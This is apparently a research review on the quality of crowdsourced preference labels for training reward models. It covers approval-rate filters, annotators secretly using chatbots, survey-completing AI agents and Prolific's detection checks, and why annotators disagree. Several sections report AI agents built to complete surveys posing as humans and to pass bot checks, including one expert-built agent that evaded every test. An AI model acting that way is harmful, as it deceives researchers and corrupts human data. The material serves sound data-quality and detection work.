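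Hauser and colleagues also recruited a group with a 99% approval rate and at least 1,000 completed tasks. This could have been a test of Matherly's advice, but they didn't interpret the results. More than 95% of the group was already on CloudResearch's approved or blocked lists. The stricter rule may have worked, but fewer than 3,500 people on all of MTurk met it, so researchers would have had a small pool to recruit from.

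Peer's own later results weakened the case for the 95% rule. In March 2021, Peer and colleagues recruited about 500 Americans each from MTurk, Prolific and MTurk through CloudResearch, all with at least 95% approval and 100 past submissions. They scored each person from 0 to 7 on attention, comprehension and honesty. The averages were 5.9 on Prolific, 5.8 through CloudResearch and 4.6 on MTurk. CloudResearch drew on the same workforce as MTurk, with the same approval threshold, but had also blocked workers it considered unreliable. This blocking therefore seems to account for most of the difference between those two samples. *Erratum to Peer et al. (2021) Data quality of platforms and panels* (2022) corrected an error in the honesty measure without changing the conclusions.

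CloudResearch's system avoids one weakness of approval rates. Researchers can bar someone from their future studies without withholding payment, so those who would never reject a submission may still be willing to bar an annotator. The company looks for people whom several researchers have barred, and combines this information with its own tests and technical checks.

### Does the rate predict quality on Prolific?

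Two studies seem to disagree about whether approval rating predicts data quality. Peer and colleagues state in their summary that it did not. Uittenhove, Jeanneret and Vergauwe (2023), in *From Lab-Testing to Web-Testing in Cognitive Research*, found that it was the only characteristic of Prolific participants that did.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. In a regression in the second study by Peer and colleagues, people with higher approval ratings had significantly higher quality scores, and the relationship did not differ significantly between the platforms. The statement in the summary may refer to differences between platforms, which approval ratings could not explain. The design also made any relationship hard to detect, because people reported their own approval rates and those rates varied little. The median in the first study was 98% on all three platforms where the researchers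 asked, and the second study admitted only people at 95% or above.

Uittenhove and colleagues recruited 300 people on Prolific with no prescreening, which left more room for differences. In a session of 30 to 45 minutes, participants completed 70 trials in which they had to remember four letters while checking sums. The researchers looked for abnormal response patterns and for two well-known memory effects that should appear when people follow the instructions. In the Prolific group, 71% met every criterion, about the same as the 73% among students who did the task online. Participants with higher approval ratings were more likely to pass, but demographic traits were not linked to passing.

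This result came from a supplementary analysis, and the main article does not report the effect size. The task was also long and repetitive, so performance depended heavily on effort. Someone who keeps rehearsing letters for 40 minutes will probably also read two chatbot responses to the end, but the study can't show whether that person would judge them well.

In the same study, Uittenhove and colleagues required 95% approval and 100 completed tasks from their 196 MTurk workers, but only 35% of them met every data quality criterion. The unfiltered Prolific group met them all at twice that rate. The choice of platform therefore mattered far more than whether researchers set an approval threshold.

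Much of this research has commercial ties. The 2021 comparison had five authors, three of whom worked at Prolific, which came out best. *Reply to MTurk, Prolific or panels?* (2021) challenged an earlier version of the comparison and pointed out these ties. Hauser and colleagues included staff of CloudResearch, whose product they tested, and Robinson and all three co-authors also worked on that test. Both companies stood to gain if researchers stopped trusting MTurk's free approval filter. But Uittenhove and colleagues, who declared no competing interests, also found that the filter failed on MTurk.

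The evidence from Prolific suggests that the approval rate probably contains some information about diligence, that a 95% threshold uses almost none of it, and that a 99% threshold uses more but excludes some good annotators. Peer and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between their filtered and unfiltered Prolific samples and advised against very strict filters, while Uittenhove and colleagues recommended prescreening by approval rate even on Prolific. None of these studies measured preference labels, but a researcher could cheaply test whether a 99% filter helps by recruiting half the annotators without it.

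### What a minimum number of submissions selects

According to Uittenhove and colleagues, MTurk automatically gave anyone with fewer than 100 approved tasks an approval rate of 100%. Researchers there therefore had a reason to combine an approval threshold with a minimum number of submissions, because without the minimum, a newcomer who did terrible work would have passed the strictest threshold. A minimum also reduces the role of luck, as the earlier table shows, but it selects for experienced participants, which has other effects.

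Prolific introduced its filter for past submissions largely to help researchers avoid experienced participants. *New prescreening filter* (Damer, 2016) presented it as a way to find "naive" participants, who haven't seen a study's methods before. Someone who recognises a classic experiment may react differently from a newcomer, which can shrink the effect the researcher wants to measure. Damer noted that researchers could also use the filter to set a minimum number of past submissions, as published annotation procedures now tend to do.

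Robinson and colleagues compared Americans on MTurk who met the usual rule with others who had completed fewer than 50 tasks. They ran the comparison twice, about a year apart.

| | Usual rule, first study | Under 50 tasks, first study | Usual rule, second study | Under 50 tasks, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all four attention checks | 81% | 79% | 91% | 79% |
| Average time in minutes | 12.7 | 17.8 | 12.2 | 18.7 |
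| Had seen a common reasoning test before | 75% | 28% | 85% | 21% |
| Christian | 38% | 54% | 34% | 51% |
| Democrat | 48% | 31% | 52% | 44% |
| Household income above $100,000 | 13% | 20% | 11% | 21% |

Newcomers were slower, but their work was mostly sound. They answered pairs of opposite personality questions slightly more consistently than experienced workers in the first study and about as consistently in the second. The standard psychology experiments also produced the expected effects in newcomers. Experienced workers did better on attention checks in the second study, perhaps because they had learned to spot them. They also did better on the reasoning test, averaging 2.0 out of 3 in both studies, while newcomers averaged 1.3 in the first and 0.8 in the second, but many experienced workers had seen the questions before.

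A researcher who looked only at test scores could therefore mistake practice for ability. The same could happen in a qualification round that reuses familiar questions, which is a reason to write new ones.

The demographic differences matter more for preference labels. A minimum of 100 tasks excluded about 35% of MTurk workers, and the newcomers in these samples were more often Christian, less often Democratic and more often well off. A researcher who set the minimum to improve data quality would also have changed the politics and religion of the sample, even without using a demographic filter. The figures come from MTurk in the late 2010s, so any such shift on Prolific today could go in a different direction.

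There is little sign that experience improves work on Prolific. In the first study by Peer and colleagues, people who spent more hours a week on Prolific had lower quality scores, while heavier users of MTurk had higher scores. In the second study, hours made no difference on Prolific. Prolific nevertheless argues that experienced participants tend to give better data, citing the memory study by Uittenhove and colleagues. But that study found a link between data quality and approval rating, which is different from the number of studies someone has completed.

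Experience could help or harm judgments of model responses, depending on the aim. Someone who has compared thousands of responses may apply a detailed rubric quickly and consistently. But they may also have learned to favor what earlier researchers rewarded, such as neat formatting, and so be a poor guide to what an ordinary user likes. The studies of experience used surveys and psychology experiments and didn't test this.

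A minimum of 200 past submissions excludes beginners and long-standing members who take studies only occasionally, so it favours people who use Prolific heavily. At the pace of the annotators in the study by Sehgal and colleagues, about 45 submissions a month, a new member would reach 200 in four to five months. Someone who takes one study a week would need almost four years.

A minimum number of past submissions also selects by when people joined. In *We recently went viral on TikTok*, Prolific recommended using the number of submissions as a rough proxy for time on the platform, and it temporarily added a filter for joining date. A researcher worried about one wave of sign-ups can use the joining date directly, without also excluding long-standing members who take part only occasionally.

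Robinson and colleagues suggest reserving places for both experienced and less experienced participants, for example 30% for people with more than 1,000 completed tasks and 70% for everyone else, which roughly matched their shares of the MTurk workforce. On Prolific, a researcher could run the same comparison task as two studies, one with a minimum of 200 past submissions and one with a maximum of 199, and use the same attention checks in both. If the less experienced group passes the checks as often but prefers different responses, the minimum has been changing the preferences in the data without making them more reliable.

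## Whether the judgement is the annotator's own: chatbots and automated answers

When an annotator chooses between two responses, the researcher sees a single click, which looks the same whether the annotator weighed both responses or asked a chatbot which was better. Researchers can tell little from approval rates about which of these the annotator did.

### Fake accounts, bots, agents and assisted people

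Prolific distinguishes four problems that people often call "bots". A fraudulent account is one where someone uses a false identity to enter studies they don't qualify for, or to take part twice. A traditional bot is a script that fills in a survey, usually with random or nonsensical answers. An AI agent is software built on a language model that reads the questions and completes the whole study without a person. In an AI-assisted submission, a person takes part, but a chatbot supplies or materially shapes at least one answer.

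Human answers are easily mistaken for automated ones. The Association for Psychological Science reports that the researcher Litman looked into MTurk responses that seemed automated and found that they came from people abroad who knew little English and filled in surveys for money. Identity checks at entry work against fake accounts and make it harder for bots and agents to take part, but they don't stop a verified annotator from using AI to answer.

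### What a chatbot's choices do to the labels

Suppose annotators are evenly split between responses A and B, and a chatbot always picks A. If 1% of the labels come from the chatbot, A's share rises to 50.5% and the score gap to 0.02, which hardly matters. At 10%, A's share is 55% and the gap is 0.20. When a third of the labels come from the chatbot, A's share is 67% and the gap is 0.69. Random clicking by careless annotators would have left A at 50%, because it only shrinks real preferences, but a chatbot can create a preference that no group of people holds.

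When an annotator submits a chatbot's verdict as their own, the label records the chatbot's preference instead of the human preference that developers are trying to measure, and the reward model will learn it as though it were human.

Majority voting protects less against chatbot use than against ordinary mistakes, because annotators who consult the same chatbot will probably get the same verdict. The pirate project kept only 5–0 and 4–1 votes. If annotators were equally likely to prefer either response in a pair, the pair had a 19% chance of entering the training data as a win for A and a 19% chance of entering as a win for B. If two of the five annotators had used a chatbot that preferred A, the chance for A would have been 50%, and B could not have won.

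Most of the evidence that chatbots make answers more alike comes from written text. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, asked people on Prolific to summarise medical abstracts. Summaries that a classifier attributed to a chatbot scored 45.6% on a measure of how similar the summaries were, against 27.1% for the rest.

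The evidence is weaker for closed questions. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and MTurk. The 46 people they suspected of using a chatbot differed from the others on six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions. For example, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. But 41 of the 46 were on MTurk and nearly everyone else was on Prolific, so the comparison is largely between two platforms. Only 67% of the 46 passed a comprehension question that all three chatbots the researchers tried could answer, so many of them may have used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest.

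Some help is harmless or even useful. An annotator who asks a chatbot what a technical term means, then chooses between the responses, has still made the judgement. Looking things up may improve the label when the task is to compare factual accuracy. Help becomes a problem when the annotator asks the chatbot which response is better.

### Counting assistance from chat histories

Sehgal and colleagues provide the best estimate of how often Prolific annotators get help from AI tools, because they could see what people had typed into ChatGPT. They first surveyed 2,500 people in the US, UK and Canada in July 2026. Of the 504 they asked directly, 11.3% said they had at some point used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study.

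The other 1,996 took part in a list experiment, which lets people admit something without revealing their individual answers. They saw a list of statements and reported only how many were true of them. Only some of the lists included the statement about AI, so the difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people it applies to. Averages of 1.64 and 1.50, for example, would give a share of 14%. The estimate was 14.2%, plus or minus about 4.5 points, so anonymity made no clear difference.

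The main analysis covered 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. They had donated their chat histories to an earlier project and also uploaded their Prolific records, so the researchers could match the timestamps of the two. In 12,564 of 712,930 submissions, across more than 127,000 studies, the participant sent at least one ChatGPT message while the study was open. The researchers used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied or materially added to an answer in those conversations. It identified such help in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% of the total (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%). The rate did not detectably rise over the roughly three years of records.

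Of these people, 68% had at least one assisted submission, but only 13.5% had help on 2% or more of their submissions. About 5% of the group, 21 people, accounted for 64% of all assisted submissions, averaging roughly 217 each, compared with fewer than seven for everyone else. Without those 21 people, the overall rate of assisted submissions would have been 0.40%. These figures imply that even they had help on only about one submission in 18.

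Two in five assisted submissions contained only one exchange with ChatGPT. In the others, the time between the first and last messages was typically 29% of the time spent on the study, which suggests that people asked about particular questions and answered the rest themselves.

For preference labels, the type of answer matters more than the overall rate of assistance. About 53% of assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other answers from a fixed range, and 55% involved something subjective, such as an attitude or an evaluation. So ChatGPT had supplied or shaped a fixed-range answer in roughly one submission in 200. Sehgal and colleagues don't give a separate rate for comparing model responses, which could be higher or lower. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies, and much specialist labelling is both.

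Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions and 99.7% of the unassisted ones. For 60 submissions with a recorded payment decision, the conversation showed that the study prohibited AI, and researchers approved all of them. This isn't surprising, because researchers rarely reject anything, but it means an approval threshold of 95% or 99% will not keep out people who use chatbots.

The 1% figure could be too low, because the researchers saw only ChatGPT conversations and 76.5% of the donors used another AI service more than once a month. It could also be too high for the whole pool, because the study covered only weekly ChatGPT users, who made up about 63% of the people in a follow-up to the survey. If nobody else ever used ChatGPT, the pool's rate would be nearer 0.6%. The language model's judgements agreed reasonably well with the lead author's on 100 submissions (Cohen's kappa,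 which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.76). Mistakes in the model's judgements could not raise the rate above 1.8%, which is what it would be if every overlapping conversation had been help.

Selection bias is harder to rule out, because people who hand over their chat histories may have less to hide. Those who declined the later request for Prolific records had used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison covers only people who had already donated once. About 2,100 others qualified for the earlier project but did not both complete it and donate, and nobody knows what their histories contain.

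The survey figures look too low compared with the chat histories. If 63% of the pool use ChatGPT weekly and 68% of those have used it on a study, then about 43% of the pool have used it on a study, three or four times as many as the survey suggests. The people who donated their histories were experienced participants, so they had had more chances to use it, and some survey respondents may have forgotten asking it a single question two years ago. Either way, annotators' own answers are a poor measure of whether they have ever used AI.

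### Why other studies report more

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers in an experiment used a language model to summarise a text. In a follow-up on Prolific in July 2023, they estimated that about a third did. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, found that 34% of participants on a popular research platform said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, compared what 928 Prolific participants typed with what they submitted, and concluded that about 9% had help from AI or another outside source.

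| Source | What it counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, MTurk | Workers summarising a text | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, Prolific | Summaries of medical abstracts | 33–35% |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | People who said they had ever had such help with open-ended questions | 34% |
| Asher and colleagues | People in three Prolific studies | About 9% |
| Xu and Malkin, Prolific | People in a five-minute survey | 8% |
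| Xu and Malkin, MTurk | People in the same survey | 84% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Weekly ChatGPT users who had ever had help | 68% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions by those users | 1% |

Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates use different units. Someone with one assisted submission in 1,750 counts fully towards the share of people who have ever used a chatbot, but hardly at all towards the share of submissions. Sehgal and colleagues got both 68% and 1% from the same records. Likewise, *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) reports that fewer than 10% of the roughly 800 people surveyed by Zhang, Xu and Alvero used language models very often.

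Chatbot use also depends on the task. Veselovsky and colleagues chose summarising because it is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. Participants had to condense about 400 words of medical prose into at least 100 words of their own. Picking the better of two short responses takes less effort, and pasting both into a chatbot may not save any time. Comparing two long technical answers is more like summarising, so a developer who needs such comparisons shouldn't count on a 1% rate.

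Estimates also vary by method when the task is the same. Veselovsky and colleagues measured chatbot use in three ways in a second experiment with 720 people. Among participants who were neither asked to avoid chatbots nor hindered from using them, the estimate was 27.6% from a classifier, 15.8% from participants' own reports and 10.9% from a set of strict rules. Across the whole experiment, the strict rules flagged 31 people, of whom only 11 admitted using a chatbot. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of people in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted, or tried to, on a page with an open question. This figure is at best an upper limit on chatbot use, since people copy text for many reasons.

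The small samples also make these rates uncertain. The 8% in Xu and Malkin's short Prolific survey was four people out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate from 2% to 19%. They expected a longer version to tempt more people, but flagged only one person out of 50. The gap between Prolific and MTurk is far too large to be chance, and all participants on both platforms had an approval rate above 98%.

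Comparisons between groups are harder to interpret if some groups use chatbots more than others. According to Zulkey, people who were male, black, Republican, college-educated or newer to Prolific were more likely to report using AI to help them write. Veselovsky and colleagues found that younger people used it more. Requiring a degree could therefore slightly raise the share of chatbot-assisted answers, and an apparent difference between young and old annotators could be partly due to younger annotators using ChatGPT more.

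### The dispute over AI agents

In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that could complete surveys coherently on its own and pass checks meant to detect it. He warned of a potential existential threat to online survey research. In 2026 Westwood and Frederick audited one platform and argued that contamination from AI answers was already substantial.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that this work fails to distinguish between people who use chatbots, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that operate undetected inside a managed pool. An agent of the last kind would need an account that passed identity checks and built up a believable history, and Westwood had not tested whether this was possible. They also complain that Westwood withheld the agent's code and that the audit did not disclose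 its questionnaire or sampling. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's work, rejected the reply in May 2026. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected agents in 11% to 16% of MTurk responses and at most 1% of responses on the other platforms. The MTurk cases looked more like older scripted bots than chatbots, because their answers were poor, while chatbots given the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Westwood declined to collaborate on the study and pointed out that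 outsiders can't verify the results without access to the tool.

That objection is fair, and a later study from outside the company partly answers it. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first tried their tests on 211 people whom they watched take the survey in person. Of these, 2.4% failed at least one of the five best tests, which is roughly the false alarm rate. On Prolific, 6.0% of 200 respondents failed, which was not a statistically significant difference from the in-person group. On MTurk, 41% failed. Some of the Prolific failures may have been people pasting text.

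The researchers also challenged experts to build agents that would escape detection. Only one agent succeeded, with full knowledge of the tests, and each run cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. That cost could fall quickly, so it offers little reassurance. Westwood is right that agents can do the work, but in 2026 few seem to be doing it on Prolific. For now, a researcher collecting preference labels there has more reason to worry about real annotators using chatbots.

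### What Prolific checks and what it guarantees

Prolific offers two "authenticity checks", which researchers can switch on in several survey tools and in its own tool for AI tasks. One looks for signs that a person used a chatbot, and the other for signs that an agent or script completed the study. According to Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?*, the chatbot check covers only free-text questions, while the bot check covers every question type. Neither check covers an annotator who asks a chatbot whether A or B is better and then clicks on A.

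Asking annotators to explain their choices gives the chatbot check text to examine. A flag doesn't prove that a chatbot made the choice, though, because the annotator may have chosen alone and used a chatbot only to phrase the reason. Prolific's *Introducing authenticity checks* also warns that the check will unfairly flag people when a task requires them to consult outside sources, so it is unsuitable for many fact-checking tasks.

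Prolific reports that the chatbot check catches 78.9% of AI-assisted responses, wrongly flags 0.6% of genuine ones, and is right 98.7% of the time when it flags something. The 98.7% figure depends on how common AI assistance is. If 1% of 10,000 responses were AI-assisted, the check would correctly flag 79 and wrongly flag 59, so only 57% of its flags would be right. At a 9% rate, 93% of its flags would be right. The published figure implies that at least a third of the responses in the test were AI-assisted. A researcher who rejects every flagged submission in an ordinary study could therefore be rejecting the work of many honest annotators.

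*Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports a test in which the bot check made no mistakes with 125 people and five agents that each took the survey 25 times. With only 125 people, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, and agents built differently might evade the check. Ordinary attention checks were little use for distinguishing agents from people, since agents passed them 68% of the time and people 86%.

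Prolific gives researchers double the cost of any submission that the bot check rates as "low authenticity", in credits for future studies (*What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*). For the $2.20 comparison task priced earlier, a company would get about $6.29 in credits per flagged submission. The offer doesn't cover agents that the check fails to flag, however strong the researcher's own evidence. It also doesn't cover real people who used a chatbot, which Prolific calls the most common kind of AI use.

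Prolific's figures on how common AI-generated responses are do not agree. Its *Methodological Justification Pack* reports that an internal audit in January 2026 flagged fewer than 0.1% of participants for them, while its guidance on answering peer reviewers puts the result of a January 2026 audit at 0.8% of responses. The first figure is a share of participants and the second a share of responses, so both can be correct only if the flagged participants supplied at least eight times their share of the responses. That is possible, given how concentrated chatbot use is, but Prolific doesn't explain the difference, and one number may be an error. *Setting standards for authentic human data collection* (Haycraft Mee, 2026) reports that a September audit flagged 0.99% of participants, about ten times the lowest figure.

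The higher numbers are close to the 1% that Sehgal and colleagues found, but this is partly a coincidence because the audits and the chat histories measure different things. Since Prolific can't see the responses researchers collect, the audits presumably rely on Prolific's own questions. The audits are unlikely to reveal how often annotators let a chatbot choose between two responses in someone else's study.

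### Reducing the influence of chatbots

Asking people not to use AI helps somewhat. In the summarising experiment, a direct request combined with measures that made copying harder cut estimated use from 27.6% to about 16%. A request alone cut it only to 24%, and people who were asked wrote summaries that kept fewer of the essential keywords. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants they asked to avoid AI, compared with four of 50 without the request, but that difference could be due to chance. Clearer instructions may help as much, since Zulkey reports that many people turned to AI when they didn't understand what a study wanted.

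Because a few people account for most of the AI assistance, Sehgal and colleagues recommend that platforms combine warning signs about each person across many studies. An individual researcher can't do that, but can limit how many labels each annotator supplies. If the busiest annotator in the persuasion study described earlier had relied on a chatbot, the chatbot would have influenced more than a quarter of the labels. PrivacyAlign limited each annotator to one short submission, so one person's reliance on a chatbot would have had a negligible effect.

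## Agreement between annotators: carelessness, ambiguity and real difference

Two annotators who read carefully and don't use a chatbot will still often choose different responses. Researchers tend to treat agreement as a sign of good labels, and some remove the annotators who agree least with the rest. Whether removing them improves the labels depends on why people disagree.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

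Percentage agreement is the share of items that two annotators gave the same label. With more than two annotators, researchers usually average over every pair. Five annotators make ten pairs. If they vote 4–1 on an item, six of those pairs agree, so agreement is 60%. If they vote 3–2, it is 40%.

Some agreement would occur even if nobody looked at the items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

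Chance agreement is how often two annotators would match if they assigned labels at random, using each label at its usual rate. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply the same idea to more than two annotators.

In PrivacyAlign, annotators marked 16.5% of responses as leaving out something relevant. Two people marking responses at random at that rate would agree about 72% of the time (0.165² + 0.835²). Observed agreement was only slightly higher, at 75.8%, so kappa is low (0.12). Tamber and colleagues report nearly the same percentage agreement for the other two judgements but much higher kappas, which implies that chance agreement was lower for those two.

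| Judgement | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the response omit something relevant? | 75.8% | about 72% | 0.120 |
| Does it leak sensitive information? | 78.4% | about 51% | 0.558 |
| Which response is better? | 78.1% | about 44% | 0.606 |

Chance agreement on preferences is below 50% because annotators could also call a tie.

Tamber and colleagues attribute the low kappa for omissions largely to how rarely annotators marked them. This is reasonable, because a rare label leaves little room for agreement above chance. For example, in a quality check in *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was zero.

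But the annotators in PrivacyAlign also hardly agreed on which responses had omissions. The published figures imply that when one annotator marked an omission, another marked the same response only about 27% of the time, compared with 16.5% by chance. For leaks, the figure was about 81%. A likely reason is that annotators saw the two messages but not the emails and files the agent had read, so they could usually spot a missing detail only if the other message contained it.

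The 78.1% agreement on preferences is probably higher than an ordinary set of pairs would produce, because the researchers kept only pairs for which at least two of their three language-model judges agreed on a winner. After giving a first answer, annotators also saw an AI-written summary of how the messages differed and could revise their choice. The interface warned them if they preferred a message they had marked as leaking over one they had not, but they could ignore the warning.

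### The same person judging again

Self-consistency is how often an annotator who judges the same item twice gives the same answer. It roughly indicates how much disagreement to expect even among annotators with identical tastes.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 79%. Choices first rated "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on those rated "much better".

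Suppose every annotator has a favourite in each pair but picks it only 80% of the time. Someone who judges a pair twice will make the same choice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and so will two annotators with the same favourite. Two people who agree on 68% of pairs may therefore have the same tastes.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, measured consistency within a single sitting. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries whom an earlier project had recruited on Prolific. Each person talked to four models, ranked them, and rated each one from 0 to 100. The researchers turned the ratings into a second ranking and compared it with the first. The same model came top in both rankings 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, averaged 0.57, so the two rankings put nearly four in five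 pairs of models in the same order.

People gave both answers within minutes of each other and about the same conversations, so their consistency over days would probably be lower than 68.8%. Kirk and colleagues also had a language model play the part of each person. It picked that person's favourite 40.1% of the time when it read their conversations, and 32.3% when it held its own conversations. Both results are poor, but 68.8% is a fairer ceiling than 100%, since people matched their own answers only that often.

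The preferences researchers find also depend on how they measure them. People's ratings and the prices they said they would pay indicated the same favourite 72.3% of the time, but their stated preferences matched their behaviour, such as which model they wrote to first, only about 30% to 39% of the time.

People's general wishes were steadier than their individual choices. Two years after describing how they wanted AI to behave, 92.0% agreed that the description still fitted. They could see their original descriptions, which makes it easy to agree, and almost half made some edits. Still, a person can have lasting preferences and judge any one pair of outputs unreliably.

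### Three causes of the same disagreement

Careless annotators disagree with others because they click without reading. Careful annotators may disagree when an item is ambiguous, either because the responses are about equally good or because the instructions don't say what "better" means. Some careful annotators also have stable differences in taste or values, and would disagree however clear the instructions were.

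As an earlier example showed, a response X can get 70% of the choices for different reasons. Two annotators drawn at random will agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time in each case, so the agreement rate doesn't show which reason applies either. A researcher can learn more by asking annotators to judge the pair again and by adding some pairs in which one response plainly answers the wrong question.

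| Why X gets 70% of choices | Same person makes the same choice again | Annotators get an obvious pair right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of annotators always prefer X and 30% always prefer Y | 100% | 100% |
| Everyone finds the pair close and picks X 70% of the time | 58% | 100% |
| 40% always prefer X and 60% click at random | 70% | 70% |

Real data mix all three, but the evidence suggests that carelessness often explains only a small part of the disagreement. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people compared arguments and chose the more persuasive one. Those who passed both attention checks agreed only 56.0% of the time, with an alpha of 0.118. Random clicking alone would explain agreement that low only if about 65% of them had clicked at random. Two checks should catch most people who aren't reading, though not all.

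Many disagreements are about whether there is a difference worth reporting. In 63% of the conflicts between annotators in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), one annotator chose a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, kappa averaged 0.68. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human annotators comparing research ideas gave exactly the same verdict 44.0% of the time but picked opposite sides only 10% of the time. If a study offers no tie option, annotators who see no difference still have to pick a side, so some of the apparent disagreement in its labels will be arbitrary.

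### Is the ambiguity in the items?

If some pairs of responses are hard to judge, people should disagree about the same pairs when a researcher asks in a different way. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 graduate students in computer science and 720 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset. The same two students judged each pair in two formats, at different times. In one format they rated each response from 1 to 5. In the other they chose the better response, or neither, and said how much better their choice was.

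The two formats produced similar levels of agreement. Pairs of students agreed 59% of the time when they chose directly, and 54% of the time when the researchers inferred their choices from their ratings. This is evidence against the common belief that people make comparisons more consistently than ratings.

But the students disagreed about different pairs in each format. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if two students' ratings were at least three points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the correlation between the formats in how much students disagreed was 0.2. They conclude that very few items are ambiguous under all conditions, and that difficulty depends more on the design of the task.

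That conclusion may be too strong. With only two people per item, chance has a large effect on whether an item looks ambiguous, which would keep the overlap low even if some items really were harder than others. More strikingly, individual students gave the same verdict in both formats only 60% of the time, about as often as two students agreed within the same format. At least in this group, much of the disagreement may therefore not reflect lasting differences between people. But the students had a similar education, and a more varied group could easily differ more.

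The study also gives a reason to distrust the popular remedy of dropping ambiguous items. For direct comparisons, doing so raised a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses from 0.43 to 0.72. The researchers suggest that a developer could discard these items and be left with high-quality data, but deleting disagreements will always raise agreement. A better test is whether the remaining labels match what the same students said in the other format, and that match rose only from 60% to 62%. The pirate project's rule of dropping 3–2 votes has the same weakness, because it guarantees high agreement among the five people who voted, but a new group might not agree on the remaining pairs.

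Unclear instructions add to the disagreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined to encourage personal interpretations. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that many projects do this by accident. When asked to judge whether a response is "harmless", one annotator may apply what they take to be company policy, another their community's standards, and a third their own view, so they would disagree partly because they were answering different questions.

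### When annotators agree and are wrong

Agreement can also come from a bias that annotators share. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) recruited native English speakers with a 100% approval rate on Prolific for *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. To check attention, they included a response to a completely different prompt in some pairs. Annotators rated the mismatched response lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all were paying attention. They also agreed fairly well about which responses contained factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a chance-corrected measure that handles rare labels better than kappa.

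In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write either cautiously or assertively, and asked annotators to mark errors. The instructions suggested checking facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then examined a sample of 300 responses themselves.

| Style of response | Annotators found a factual error in | The researchers found one in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
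| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Annotators reported the fewest errors in the assertive responses, which contained the most. The researchers admit that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased, since they knew what they were testing, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Hiring more annotators of the same kind wouldn't have helped much, because the study already combined four judgements per response. An approval filter wouldn't have helped much either, because every annotator already had a perfect record.

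The error rates come from 2023 models, but annotators still reward qualities other than accuracy. In the 2025 experiment by Kirk and colleagues, each additional 100 characters in a first response multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. People also gave higher ratings to models that flattered them or avoided disagreeing, even after the researchers adjusted for length. When annotators agree that one response is better, developers should therefore check separately whether it is true.

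### Selecting annotators who agree

OpenAI used agreement with its researchers' labels to help choose annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test that included a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. The researchers also wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful text.

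The screened annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a second group from the same suppliers who had taken no screening test. The groups differed in other ways, so this doesn't mean that screening reduced agreement, but there is no sign that screening increased it. The screening cutoff was also demanding, given that researchers on an earlier OpenAI project on summaries agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

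Selecting people this way can have a much larger effect when tastes really differ. Suppose 70% of annotators always prefer X, a warm response, and 30% always prefer Y, a brief one. Two random annotators agree 58% of the time. Someone who prefers X agrees with 70% of the pool, and someone who prefers Y agrees with 30%. If a researcher drops everyone who agrees with less than half of the others, agreement will rise to 100% without any improvement in the annotators' work, because everyone who consistently prefers Y will have been removed.

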